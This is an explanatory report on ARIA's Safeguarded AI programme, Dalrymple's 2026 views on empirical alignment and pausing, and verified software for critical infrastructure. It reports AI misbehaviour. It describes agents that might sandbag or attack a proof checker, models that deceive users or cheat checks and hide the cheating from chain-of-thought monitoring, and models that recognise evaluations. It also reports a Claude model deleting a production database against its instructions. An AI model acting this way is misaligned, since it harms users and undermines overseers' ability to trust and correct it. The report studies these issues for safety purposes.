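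Ammann recognises this problem, and the tools strand includes software that looks for hidden assumptions, shows people unusual cases and directs their attention to the most important decisions. She hopes this will let a small team supervise a much larger number of agents. But if AI also chooses what the team sees, the team needs an independent way to check that choice.

An uncooperative agent could also do poor work on purpose or claim it could not find a proof. This would not get a false proof past the checker, but the plan would lose the speed it depends on. A more hostile agent might attack the checker. Ammann wants the checker to sit close to the model, possibly on the same machines, so that agents get answers quickly. That makes it especially important to isolate the checker from the agents.

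In one respect, the new plan relies more on alignment than the old one did. In the April 2025 design, AI systems no more capable than people would help experts write the world models and specifications. A much more capable AI, too dangerous to release, would work in the sealed facility and have to prove that each of its answers was the only correct one. ARIA cancelled that facility along with the machine-learning strand. The programme now depends on agents built from the companies' frontier models, which the companies align by training and testing, without proof.

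## Early 2026: David Dalrymple accepts alignment judged by observation

While still directing Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple concluded that ordinary training was working much better than he had expected. He came to accept *empirical alignment*, which means training models to behave well and judging the result by observation and testing rather than proof. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The new figure assumed no further progress on alignment.

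Dalrymple explained his reasons that month in two dialogues on LessWrong. In the first, he debated whether language models have learned what goodness is with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects that help people coordinate on slowing AI down. He told Alfour that within the past year the balance had tipped in favour of continuing: "it's too late now, the only way out is through". The second dialogue was with tutor vals, the pseudonym of a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety.

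### How Dalrymple's beliefs changed

Dalrymple divided his views into three periods. Some months later, after handing over the programme, he added details in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

| Period | What he believed | What persuaded him |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2012 | A machine that was better than people at all kinds of thinking would also be better at morality | Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read at the age of eight |
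| 2016–2023 | AI could become dangerously capable without any moral understanding | AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and then AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed AlphaGo without studying any human games |
| 2025–2026 | That is still possible, but the most efficient way to build capable AI also teaches it human concepts, including moral ones | Conversations with newer language models |

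During the second period he worked at Oxford University, where he looked for a way to turn moral truth into a training signal. He didn't find one, and went back to formal methods and containment, which led to his plans of 2022 and 2023. Meanwhile he questioned each new language model to see whether the models were becoming wise. From GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3, he thought they were not. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in 2025, were the first that seemed to him headed in the right direction.

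Other people cannot easily check this evidence. Dalrymple called it "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence", and suggested that people talk to the models themselves.

By the time of the interview, his estimate had fallen below 5 per cent. The podcast's notes list five dangers that make up the remainder: he is wrong about the models' values, solar farms compete with food for land, someone uses AI for a biological attack, a country launches a military first strike, or two powerful coalitions go to war.

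The estimate leaves out some futures that many people would call disasters. Dalrymple told tutor vals that he did not want recognisably human systems to keep control of the distant future. In the interview he said that biological humans would inevitably lose their power over the next century or so, and that this was not necessarily bad. He also gave a 20 or 30 per cent chance of a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power, which he did not count as a catastrophe. Anyone who wants people to stay in charge would need a higher estimate than his, even if they agreed with him about how the models will behave.

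### How a model might learn to be good

A *natural abstraction* is a concept that very different minds would reach independently because it captures something real. Dalrymple's example was calculus, since aliens would probably use much the same methods as people to work out integrals. He believes that goodness is also a natural abstraction and that recent models have learned it. He set out most of the argument in the dialogue between tutor vals and davidad:

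1. A model first learns to predict a huge amount of human writing. This gives it a fairly good idea of what it means to be good and wise, along with plenty of rubbish.
2. Developers then reward some answers over others. If the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, the model may learn to cheat the check. If another AI grades the answers against written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude, the reward can reflect better judgement.
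3. Since 2024, models have also produced training data for their successors. This is an early form of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems contribute to the training or design of better AI systems. Dalrymple considers it a kind of self-reflection, which makes natural abstractions easier to find.
4. If models start close enough to good values, they will therefore get closer as they improve one another.

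Dalrymple considers a model "close enough" if it is in the right *basin*, like a ball that will roll to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on its slopes. A model is in the basin if it would more likely than not end up good after reflecting on and improving itself without outside interference. Nobody can observe this directly, because developers interfere all the time.

The first step is the least controversial. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that models pick up many humanlike motivations from this early training. Dalrymple thinks it would be almost impossible to reach the basin by training a model from scratch on rewards alone.

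To support the second step, he compared o3 with Claude Opus 4.5. He said that o3's training relied more on automatic checks and direct human management, that Opus 4.5's relied more on AI feedback, and that Opus ended up closer to good values. In the later interview he called o3 a "pathological liar". The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of AI feedback because the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

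He also cited *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code and it began behaving badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Hitler. Dalrymple concluded that a model represents good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training it to do one bad thing makes it worse in general and training it to do one good thing makes it better in general. The experiment supports the claim about bad training. He thought the claim about good training followed, and he recalled recent work that showed it but could not name its authors.

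The last two steps require that there is a truth about goodness and that reflection leads towards it. Dalrymple explains this with an unusual theory that minds in different possible worlds, unable to communicate, could still settle on a common strategy by reasoning about one another. On this view, the ethical ways of living are those favoured by the largest coalition formed this way. A commenter on the second dialogue called the theory "only a promissory note" and asked whether the largest coalition was well defined and whether its values were compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

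Someone who rejects this theory could still accept that human writing and careful feedback produce well-behaved models. But Dalrymple's case for faster self-improvement depends on models staying good after people stop supervising the training, and a person who rejects the theory would have much less reason to expect that.

### Whether a pause would be safer

Dalrymple opposed a pause because he thought openly available AI was already dangerous. He told tutor vals that anyone could use the methods behind reasoning models, and that these methods were close to giving people very dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and manipulating people's beliefs. He argued that if development stopped, attackers would keep these tools, while defenders would never get the stronger AI they needed for protections such as rewriting all critical software with proofs. He thought 2023 would have been a better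 time to pause, and called the present an "exceptionally dangerous place to pause progress".

This argument compares two risks. Let R be the chance of a catastrophe if development continues. For a pause, let h be the chance of a catastrophe while it lasts, and L the chance of one after development resumes. Considering only these risks, continuing is better if

h + (1 − h) × L > R

In January, Dalrymple put R at 5–8 per cent but gave no figure for h or L, so he estimated only one side of the comparison. He expected a freeze to go "pretty poorly", but the hacking and manipulation he had in mind could do great damage without killing everyone, so they are hard to compare with a risk of extinction.

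In the later interview, Dalrymple put L at about 2 per cent. He said that if humanity were better coordinated, it would make sense to pause for about 12 years and find enough alignment techniques to bring the risk down to that level. If L is 2 per cent and R is 5 per cent, continuing is safer only if h is above about 3 per cent. He expected serious attacks with open models over the next few years, but did not think they would be "an existential catastrophe". By his own later account, a well-coordinated pause would probably be safer than continuing, and his remaining objection was that nobody could arrange one.

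A pause that only some developers observed would be quite different. The most careful companies might stop while others continued, and L might not fall at all. Anyone who wants to settle the question has to estimate at least five things:

| What to estimate | Continuing is better if | Pausing is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from models people already have | It would be severe during a pause | People can limit it for as long as the pause lasts |
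| Effect of further progress on attack and defence | Defenders gain more | Attackers gain as much or more |
| Alignment of models far more capable than people | Present methods keep working | Present methods fail and need years of further research |
| Compliance | Important developers would ignore the pause | Nearly all of them would observe it |
| Use of the time | Little improves without stronger models | Researchers and governments make good use of it |

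The second row is a problem for Dalrymple's argument, because progress also helps attackers. He said in the interview that open models keep publicly available AI from falling far behind the best models. He also said that the coalition of well-behaved AIs he hoped for was probably still a year or two from being able to defend against people who misuse AI.

A pause would also leave existing models in use. Dalrymple told tutor vals he was building verification tools that Claude Opus 4.5 could already use. Defenders could therefore keep rewriting critical software during a pause, though probably more slowly.

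Dalrymple explained some of what ARIA's documents leave out about compliance. He told tutor vals in an interview that he saw little hope for international governance because governments had become much less interested in AI safety and cooperation since 2023, open models kept improving, and China was making progress in chip production. He cited a Reuters report from late 2025 on a huge Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. He thought China's leaders had enough reason to expect this effort to succeed that an agreement to slow down no longer made strategic sense for them.

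His lower estimate of the risk also weakens the case for an agreement. In the game from his 2024 thesis, agreements fail if the chance of an accident is below about a third, or about 9 per cent for very patient players. His lower estimate of 5–8 per cent is below both thresholds, while an estimate of 40–50 per cent would be above them. An accident in that game is not quite the same as extinction, but Dalrymple made a similar point in the interview. He said that countries would easily agree to stop if everyone believed the risk was 50 per cent or more, but that few people believed this. He thought a serious warning incident might still change their minds. He also believed that the United States and China could agree to restrict their most capable models to vetted organisations, because such an agreement would let both continue to race.

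tutor vals raised several doubts near the end of the dialogue. Training still cost so much that open developers might not yet pose an existential risk. A pause seemed likely to lower the risk under many different theories of AI, while Dalrymple's plan relied heavily on his impressions of a few models. There could also be hidden ways out of the basin. Dalrymple replied only with some distinctions, such as the one between being in the basin and having reached the bottom, and left the list unfinished.

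*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, shares some of Dalrymple's pessimism about a pause. It describes society's lack of preparation as perhaps the best argument for a pause, but doubts that a pause is practical or that governments would use the time wisely.

Other researchers thought the outcome depended more on efforts to reduce the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, had written that political will, international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7 per cent, Transformer reported. Dalrymple estimated a similar risk, 5–8 per cent, without any of these.

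### Why Dalrymple still wants proofs

A model with good values can still be unreliable, just as a doctor who cares about patients can prescribe the wrong dose, and Dalrymple never suggested otherwise. He told Alfour that he would not use AI in critical systems without formal verification, because models still made too many mistakes. In the same month, he warned in The Guardian that people could not assume advanced AI was reliable.

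Dalrymple also distinguished between learning what goodness is and acting on it consistently. A calculus student may understand differentiation and still get an exam question wrong. Similarly, he thought the best models understood goodness but did not always act on it, especially under pressure from a hostile user. In his view, people could trust such models to "have their heart in the right place" without trusting them to avoid mistakes.

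Proofs would help with what Dalrymple described to tutor vals as the "residual confabulations and deceptions". A *confabulation* is a false statement that a model makes with no sign of knowing that it is false. If a model writes a program and says that the program never reads outside its own memory, the claim may be mistaken or deliberately misleading. A proof checker can settle whether the claim is true without determining whether the model meant to mislead.

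This doesn't work for claims that nobody can specify precisely. A checker cannot show that medical advice is kind or that a summary is fair, and Dalrymple relies on the model's values for such things. The original plan for Safeguarded AI would have limited the most capable models to work that people could specify. Dalrymple estimated in the interview that tasks with a provably unique answer account for 5 to 12 per cent of economic output. Accepting empirical alignment allows AI to be used in the rest of the economy, but without guarantees.

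By the time of the interview, he also had a new use for proofs, which was to help AI agents rely on one another's software. He expected many well-behaved AIs and some rogue ones, and wanted the well-behaved ones to form a coalition for defence. Its members might run on different models and work for different owners, so they would need to check one another's work. With formal tools, one agent could check a proof about another's software and accept the software if the proof was valid, even if it had no information about the agent that wrote it.

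Dalrymple gave an example from biological defence. An AI-run factory could make protective masks during an outbreak, but people would worry about what else it might produce. Engineers would prove that the factory can make only masks, rather than try to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. He had not worked out how the coalition would start, which he called "a bit of a gap in my strategy".

### Alfour's objections

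Alfour first objected that current models deceive their users. He said Claude Opus often misled him, both in conversation and in the programming tool Cursor, and that giving it more power would go terribly. Dalrymple agreed that models still often try to deceive people and blamed two causes. He said companies write hostile instructions full of capital letters and threats, which make good behaviour less likely. He also said developers reward models for passing tests when training them to write code, which encourages a "cheating personality".

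These explanations are plausible, but they make Dalrymple's theory hard to test. He takes a model's good behavior as a sign of its underlying values but attributes its deceptions to bad training or bad instructions. In the comments on the *Dialogue*, he wrote that he still encountered subtle deceptions every day, but thought he could perceive a more truthful tendency beneath them that would prevail if models improved themselves without constraints. A clear test would compare how often models deceive people when the models differ only in how much AI feedback they received.

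Alfour also thought that long conversations were weak evidence. He argued that people who spend time with anything that talks back pick up its associations and tastes without noticing. Users who dislike a model's answers also leave, so those who stay are partly self-selected. Alfour would have given more weight to tests of how models behaved in many realistic moral situations, or to the independent judgement of people widely recognised as moral.

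Dalrymple had more than a thousand hours of experience with language models and believed people like him could get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. He said that, as safeguards, he kept several explanations in mind and compared how different models, or the same model with different instructions, responded to the same text. In late 2024 and again in 2025, he also took a week off and talked to people before deciding whether to continue.

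Dalrymple also conceded that he would have "stayed away from LLMs" to protect his own judgement, but he thought it more important to find out what was happening inside them. He wanted some people to avoid language models altogether, in case the models were subtly changing everyone else's beliefs.

The commenters then discussed how to tell whether this had happened. Dalrymple advised people to insist on honesty and learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions. One commenter replied that this advice was harmful, because if people keep objecting to lies until they no longer see any, the model may have stopped lying or its lies may have become too subtle for them to notice. It would be better evidence if a model stopped lying after one or two objections and never moved on to subtler lies. This is a strong point, and it also applies to developers who train a model until their own tests no longer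 find any deception.

Alfour's third objection was that good conversation does not make anyone fit for power. He argued that much of what people know about goodness is in how they have built their societies, not in any individual's moral sense. He thought most people would do terrible things with enormous power, and he expected the same of Claude. Dalrymple agreed that a single all-powerful AI would be bad, but did not expect one. Companies were already running millions of copies of Claude, and no copy had much advantage over the others.

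Alfour answered that a million copies would still lie to him. Copies of one model tend to share its faults. Dalrymple returned to the question in the interview and imagined 20 AIs working together, each with a one in a thousand chance of turning against the group on any given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least 11 of them turn on the same day is less than one in 10²⁷. If one flaw affects them all at once, that chance is one in a thousand, and the group fails about once every three years on average.

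The proposal therefore depends on how independent the AIs' failures are. Dalrymple thought that giving the AIs different instructions would probably make them diverse enough, and that using models from several companies would be better. The first suggestion is doubtful, because different instructions don't remove a fault that all copies of a model share from training.

Dalrymple did not want current models to have every kind of power. Alfour asked him about agents that could persuade nine out of ten people to do most things within five minutes. Dalrymple gave a 20–60 per cent chance that this ability would be enough to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and said that giving it to AI would be good only if models also became much harder to push into bad behaviour. He was less worried about models improving themselves without supervision, though they might acquire such an ability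 that way.

Several commenters found other gaps in the argument. One wrote that a model may know what goodness means and not care about it. They also expected most failures to involve many agents, such as a shipping agent dealing with a scammer's agent, because well-intentioned systems can still produce bad results together. Another suggested that models might have learned the dominant moral views of a particular culture rather than goodness itself, and said that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes gave different answers on the war in Ukraine and on drug use when asked in Russian. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same moral questions in many languages. Inconsistent answers would count against the claim that the model had learned goodness itself, though consistent answers would not prove that goodness is a natural abstraction.

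Alfour and Dalrymple named some results that might settle their disagreement, though these would not help anyone decide about a pause in 2026. Alfour would change his mind if people reliably solved coordination problems, or settled old moral disputes, such as those over abortion and prisons, in a way that became common knowledge. Dalrymple predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would be gone by 2032.

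### How models behaved later in 2026

Several kinds of evidence became available sooner, including the misalignment score, a developer's own summary of how often a model behaves badly in simulated situations. Dalrymple told tutor vals that these scores had reached a turning point around mid-2024, when models began to produce more of their successors' training data. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written rules.

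The scores are limited evidence for Dalrymple's theory. He told Alfour that Anthropic's score was not a very reliable measure of goodness. Models may also recognise the tests. Dalrymple thought that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps in the wrong direction. He blamed this on too much training with automatic checks, and thought that Claude Fable 5 was back on track.

Even a real improvement in alignment may not be enough. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution, said that in each report, developers announce that they have reduced the last model's bad behaviour by, for example, two-thirds, and then describe a new kind. If the rate of bad behaviour falls by two-thirds while companies give models ten times as much work, the number of incidents more than triples. The essay likewise concludes that alignment is improving too slowly for the growing stakes, and that models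 are not yet aligned well enough to take over alignment research.

An earlier OpenAI experiment is relevant to Dalrymple's explanation of why models deceive people. As Labenz summarised it, researchers trained a model not to plan cheating in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. This helped at first, but where the task still rewarded cheating, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, which made the cheating much harder to detect.

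This fits Dalrymple's diagnosis of o3 well, but it doesn't show that his remedy works. He would like a model to grade its own work, with test results as only part of the evidence, because he thinks problems start when a less capable system controls the rewards of a more capable one. But if the model is its own grader, any drift in its values also affects the grading.

In a newer, more encouraging experiment at Anthropic, researchers interrupted a model in the middle of a task, asked it how it should approach the work, and trained it on answers that fitted Claude's constitution. According to Labenz, the model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. Dalrymple thought this was a good idea. The result suggests that written principles can improve a model's actions as well as its answers. But the researchers trained the model on approved answers, so the result is not evidence that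 models would improve without supervision.

Models also made serious mistakes in real work. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a user's live production database. By its own account, it was trying to fix a credentials problem and guessed, without checking, that its command would affect only a test version. It also wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that its instructions ruled out destructive commands unless the user requested them.

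This is weak evidence of bad values, since the account describes a careless mistake and a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. It is better evidence for Dalrymple's view that good intentions do not make a model reliable. The model also quoted an angry order in capital letters never to guess, which is the kind of instruction he blames for bad behaviour, though a single case cannot show whether the wording made a difference.

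Andon Labs, which has AI models run simulated businesses, found that Claude played ruthlessly while OpenAI's GPT models played fairly. Dalrymple attributed this to *inoculation prompting*, a technique in which Anthropic tells Claude during training that it is in an evaluation and that trying to break the evaluation is helpful. This is meant to stop Claude learning that it is the kind of AI that cheats. Dalrymple suspected that Claude had instead learned that evaluations are games in which the usual rules don't apply. He thought an AI should treat simulations as real, because it can never be sure that it is in one.

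He admitted he could not prove this. If he is right, Claude's good behaviour depends on recognising when a situation is real, and it might treat real people ruthlessly if it mistook them for part of a test.

If Anthropic's training had given Claude a clear lead in good values, one would expect Claude to play at least as fairly as GPT. The result therefore does not support the idea that Claude's training is the better route to good values. It does not refute Dalrymple's comparison of Opus 4.5 with o3, because ruthless play in a simulation is only one kind of bad behaviour, and he thought the industry had since learned from o3. He also thought some versions of Claude were steps backwards, which suggests that the details of training matter more than which company does it.

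Dalrymple also argued that competition would correct bad training, because misaligned products don't sell. Labenz was less sure. OpenAI had released o3 despite the lying Dalrymple complained of, and Anthropic had released both versions he considered steps backwards. Competition may lead companies to correct such faults in later models, but only after people have used the earlier ones.

All this evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports little sign that current models scheme against people or collude with one another, so developers can use models to monitor other models. Its author considers this perhaps the most important good news so far, but warns that if models started to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard. According to Transformer, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said researchers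 were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

Labenz suggested that within two years an AI might do three months' work on a single request, with perhaps a one in a thousand chance of actively working against the user. Dalrymple agreed with this forecast but thought that groups of AIs could keep such failures contained, so he gave the example of 20 AIs working together. In 2024, he had given an example of a specification that allowed less than a one in ten thousand chance of an AI controller harming someone. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them helps explain why he still won't rely on a model's good intentions when it runs a critical system.

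## From May 2026: verified software to defend critical infrastructure

A power grid has to withstand attackers even if most AI models have good values, because someone will misuse the rest. Once dangerous models are widely available, defenders can only reduce the harm people can do with them. The online essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* calls this approach AI resilience, a backup for when a model's safeguards fail or someone bypasses them.

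For software, resilience means removing the flaws that let attackers into the systems society depends on. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro listed critical infrastructure among several uses of proof. In May 2026, ARIA made cybersecurity the first application of Safeguarded AI and offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build secure software and prove it correct.

### Why ARIA thinks defenders can win

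AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In its call for proposals, ARIA noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems. The flaw allowed anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD to crash it.

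Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies recommended roughly this in an open letter in 2026. According to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), the companies wanted infrastructure operators to have advanced AI and to fix dangerous flaws faster, but committed no money. Even with repairs, attackers keep an advantage because defenders have to close every way in, and fixing one flaw does not show that it was the last.

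ARIA argues that proofs could reverse this advantage:

1. A purely digital attack consists of sending data to a program, over a network or inside a machine.
2. The attack works by making the program do something its designers did not intend.
3. If the designers can specify everything the program may do, and prove that the code never does anything else, no input will produce unintended behaviour.
4. The attacker then has nothing left to find, however capable the attacker's AI is.

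The third step is the difficult one because the specification or the assumptions about the hardware may be wrong. ARIA accepts this, so it also pays people to attack the verified systems. It limits the argument to what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes staff being deceived, incorrect settings, tampering by suppliers, and physical clues such as a chip's power consumption.

### The helicopter and the Red Team

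ARIA's main precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to lead the programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers tried to make real vehicles resistant to hacking. They developed their methods on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

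The programme had a strict *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. The attackers, a group of professional hackers called the Red Team, had the source code and all design documents but could not touch the vehicles. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can repeat them on many machines at once. It assumed the hardware was correct.

The Red Team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It could take over the quadcopter in mid-air and crash the legitimate operator's computer. The researchers then had three phases of 18 months each to do better:

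- **Phase 1:** They rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that it never misuses memory, that it ignores malformed messages and messages without valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The Red Team tried for six weeks to break in by radio and failed.
- **Phase 2:** They divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments. One held the verified code, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program. Boeing did much the same in the helicopter. The Red Team received full administrator rights in the Linux compartment, but in six weeks it could not get out or disrupt either vehicle. In one test it attacked the quadcopter from the inside during a flight. The camera program was destroyed, and the quadcopter flew on.
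- **Phase 3:** They added a verified *geofence*, which overrides any other command that would take the aircraft out of a permitted area. In the final demonstration, neither a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malware nor a camera that arrived with malware could make the helicopter leave its zone.

The compartments relied on seL4, the verified *microkernel* (a minimal operating-system core) described earlier. It controls which programs can use which memory and which can send messages to one another. Its developers proved that the code is correct, that it enforces access rights, and that it can keep two compartments from interfering with each other. They also proved that the machine code behaves like their C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

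Phase 2 is the most useful precedent for old infrastructure because it protected a helicopter that still contained unsafe software. Fisher and colleagues compare the method to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

The tests are less informative about attackers with modern AI, because a human team's failure to break in during six weeks does not show what thousands of AI agents could do in a year. Against such agents, defenders would have to rely on the proofs, which covered selected properties and not the whole vehicle. An attacker could still jam the radio, for example. The published account also comes from people who ran or worked for the programme, although the Red Team had a strong incentive to find a way in.

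### 480,000 lines of proof

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its proof takes up about 480,000. According to Fisher and colleagues, designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and improving the proof tools took nine more. ARIA puts the cost of verifying it higher, at about 27 person-years. Even at 11 person-years for every 10,000 lines, a program of a million lines would need 1,100 person-years of proof. The true figure would probably be higher, since larger programs have more parts that affect one another. In 2006 there were fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the world by one estimate.

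The effort also depends on the kind of program. Fisher and colleagues estimate that CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took only three person-years, although ARIA says six. A compiler's specification fits in one sentence: the program it produces must behave as the source code prescribes. CompCert also works in more than ten separate passes, so its developer could prove each one correct separately. A microkernel has no such short specification, and its parts are hard to separate.

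Verified software also tends to be slower, because every shortcut in the code needs its own proof. To pass a standard message between programs, seL4 takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel. Companies that are not liable for flaws in their software have little reason to accept the delay and expense.

CompCert does show that verification can prevent bugs. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. CompCert had a few, in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware. The researchers found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, but they found none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time.

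Fisher and colleagues concluded that engineers should verify a small core and use it to contain everything else. They also advised writing a program and its proof together, because proving an existing program correct is harder. Operators of old control systems would therefore have to replace code or put something new in front of it. Ammann expects AI to remove much of the labour, and proofs written largely by AI have since become much bigger.

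### A verified firewall for a pumping station

In his November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple had already suggested putting a verified firewall in front of old systems. He said that power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for many connections that now run over the internet. The firewall would secure each of these connections from one point to another. He preferred this kind of project partly because researchers get results much faster in information technology than in other fields, and he expected AI to change society soon.

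For example, a water company that controls a remote pump from a central office would install one small device at each end of the connection. The device in the office encrypts and signs every command, and the device at the pump station checks the command before passing it to the pump. The pump and its old controller stay as they are.

Dalrymple did not list the properties to prove, but ARIA's later examples of similar components suggest a specification. Whatever data arrives from the internet, the station's device passes on a command only if:

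- the office's device sent exactly that command;
- the company's rules allow that sender to give that command to that pump;
- the station's device has not delivered the same command before.

The last condition stops an attacker from recording a genuine order to start the pump and resending it later. The proof would also have to show that malformed data cannot crash the device or corrupt its memory, and that a key stops working once the company cancels it. In related work on power grids, Nemouchi, Etigowni and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify requirements for a "zero-trust" design, in which being inside the network is not enough to give a device access (*Formally verified ZTA requirements for OT/ICS environments with Isabelle/HOL*).

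Several attacks would remain. An attacker could flood the connection so that no commands arrive, so the pump needs a safe way to run without them. Anyone who controls the office computer or steals the keys can send harmful commands with a valid signature. The company may also write the wrong rules, and a proof that the device enforces them does not help if they let everyone in. Ranathunga, Roughan and colleagues (2019) note in *ForestFirewalls* that people often configure firewalls by hand and inevitably make errors, with potentially catastrophic results in the networks that control power and water.

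Two attacks show where the device would help. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, attackers probably entered through a firewall, according to the trade site IIoT World. Verified code could remove that kind of weakness if the attackers used a flaw in the firewall's software rather than a stolen password. In July 2026, attackers reached the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota directly over the internet. They changed addresses and passwords, operators lost control, and the FBI reported flooding and loss of pressure. A verified firewall in front of the equipment should have kept out anyone without credentials, but so should a properly configured ordinary one. The Minnesota attack is therefore better evidence that utilities need to install protection than that the protection needs to be verified.

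IIoT World recommends *data diodes*, devices whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A diode is simpler than a verified firewall and lets a company monitor a pump without exposing it. But the diode also blocks commands to the pump, so it cannot replace a connection used for remote control.

### ARIA's £20 million call

The May 2026 call copied HACMS's division between builders and attackers but shortened the cycle from 18 months to eight weeks. ARIA planned to give three to six *Blue Teams* about £2.5–3.5 million each to build software components and prove their main security properties. A *Red Team* would receive £2–3 million to attack all the components. Work was due to start on 1 September 2026 and end in November 2027.

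Each cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the Red Team's attacks, and one for studying the results and choosing the next target. The schedule leaves room for about seven cycles. The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams work throughout. ARIA expects a typical Blue Team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, which could be around half of its grant.

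Applicants have to state their threat model, the exact properties they will prove, whether the proof covers the source code or the machine code, and everything they take for granted. They must also make AI central to the work and have a plausible plan for getting people to use the result. ARIA gave six examples of suitable targets:

| Component | What the proof would show | What it would leave out |
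|---|---|---|
| Control software for a private network using WireGuard, an encryption protocol | Devices can find and reach only what the access rules permit, even after keys change | The encrypted connection itself; the issuing of identities |
| Server for SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely | Data from a stranger cannot corrupt memory or open a session | The encryption algorithms and the operating system |
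| Server for TLS, which protects web traffic | Nobody can force weaker encryption or fake a successful login | The encryption algorithms, hardware and operating system |
| Output path of an AI system | Every answer or action passes through every required check | Whether the checks are any good |
| Proof checker | Every theorem it accepts follows from its axioms | The AI systems that search for proofs |
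| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools and files it has permission for | Whether the agent behaves well within its permissions |

The fourth and sixth examples resemble Dalrymple's gatekeeper but would guarantee much less. The proofs would show that the output cannot bypass the checks, or that the agent cannot exceed its permissions, but not that the output is safe.

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. It had still not named the teams in November. At the lowest sums in the call, seven Blue Teams and one Red Team would cost £19.5 million, almost the whole budget. But ARIA kept the call open for more Blue Teams, with a cut-off on 31 October, and was still offering £2.5–3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. So it must have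 found more money or given some of the first projects less than planned.

The sums are small compared with other spending on cyber defence. In October 2026 the British government put £130 million into AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). ARIA's best chance of a large effect is to verify components that many other systems already rely on. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

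### Old equipment

Even good components take a long time to reach a power station, because operators depend on old programs and cannot easily shut down a grid or a waterworks to replace them. ARIA therefore prefers components that an operator can add at an important boundary without redesigning the system, such as the firewall or a verified program for installing software updates.

HACMS supports this choice but also shows its practical difficulties. Within six months, the researchers had replaced the quadcopter's processor with a more powerful one to make room for the new software. Boeing's engineers could work on one helicopter at a time, whereas a national grid has thousands of devices from many manufacturers. Most operators could not install the results of ARIA's projects before 2028, while attackers can use a new model on the day it appears.

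Boundary protection also doesn't stop an authorised sender from giving a dangerous order, but a verified limit inside the machine can. The pump controller in the first section keeps the pressure below 10 bar. If it applied that rule to remote orders too, it would refuse any order to exceed the limit, whoever sent it. The helicopter's geofence worked this way against the disloyal maintenance worker. This approach requires a limit that engineers can state in advance and equipment that can enforce it, so it suits pressures and flight zones better than, for example, a grid operator's decisions during a storm.

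### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the hackers had spent months on preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

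Proofs about software can't prevent a sham interview, because it deceives a person. ARIA's definition of "pure cyber" excludes this kind of deception. If deceived employees give attackers valid credentials, a verified login server will let the attackers in, as its specification requires.

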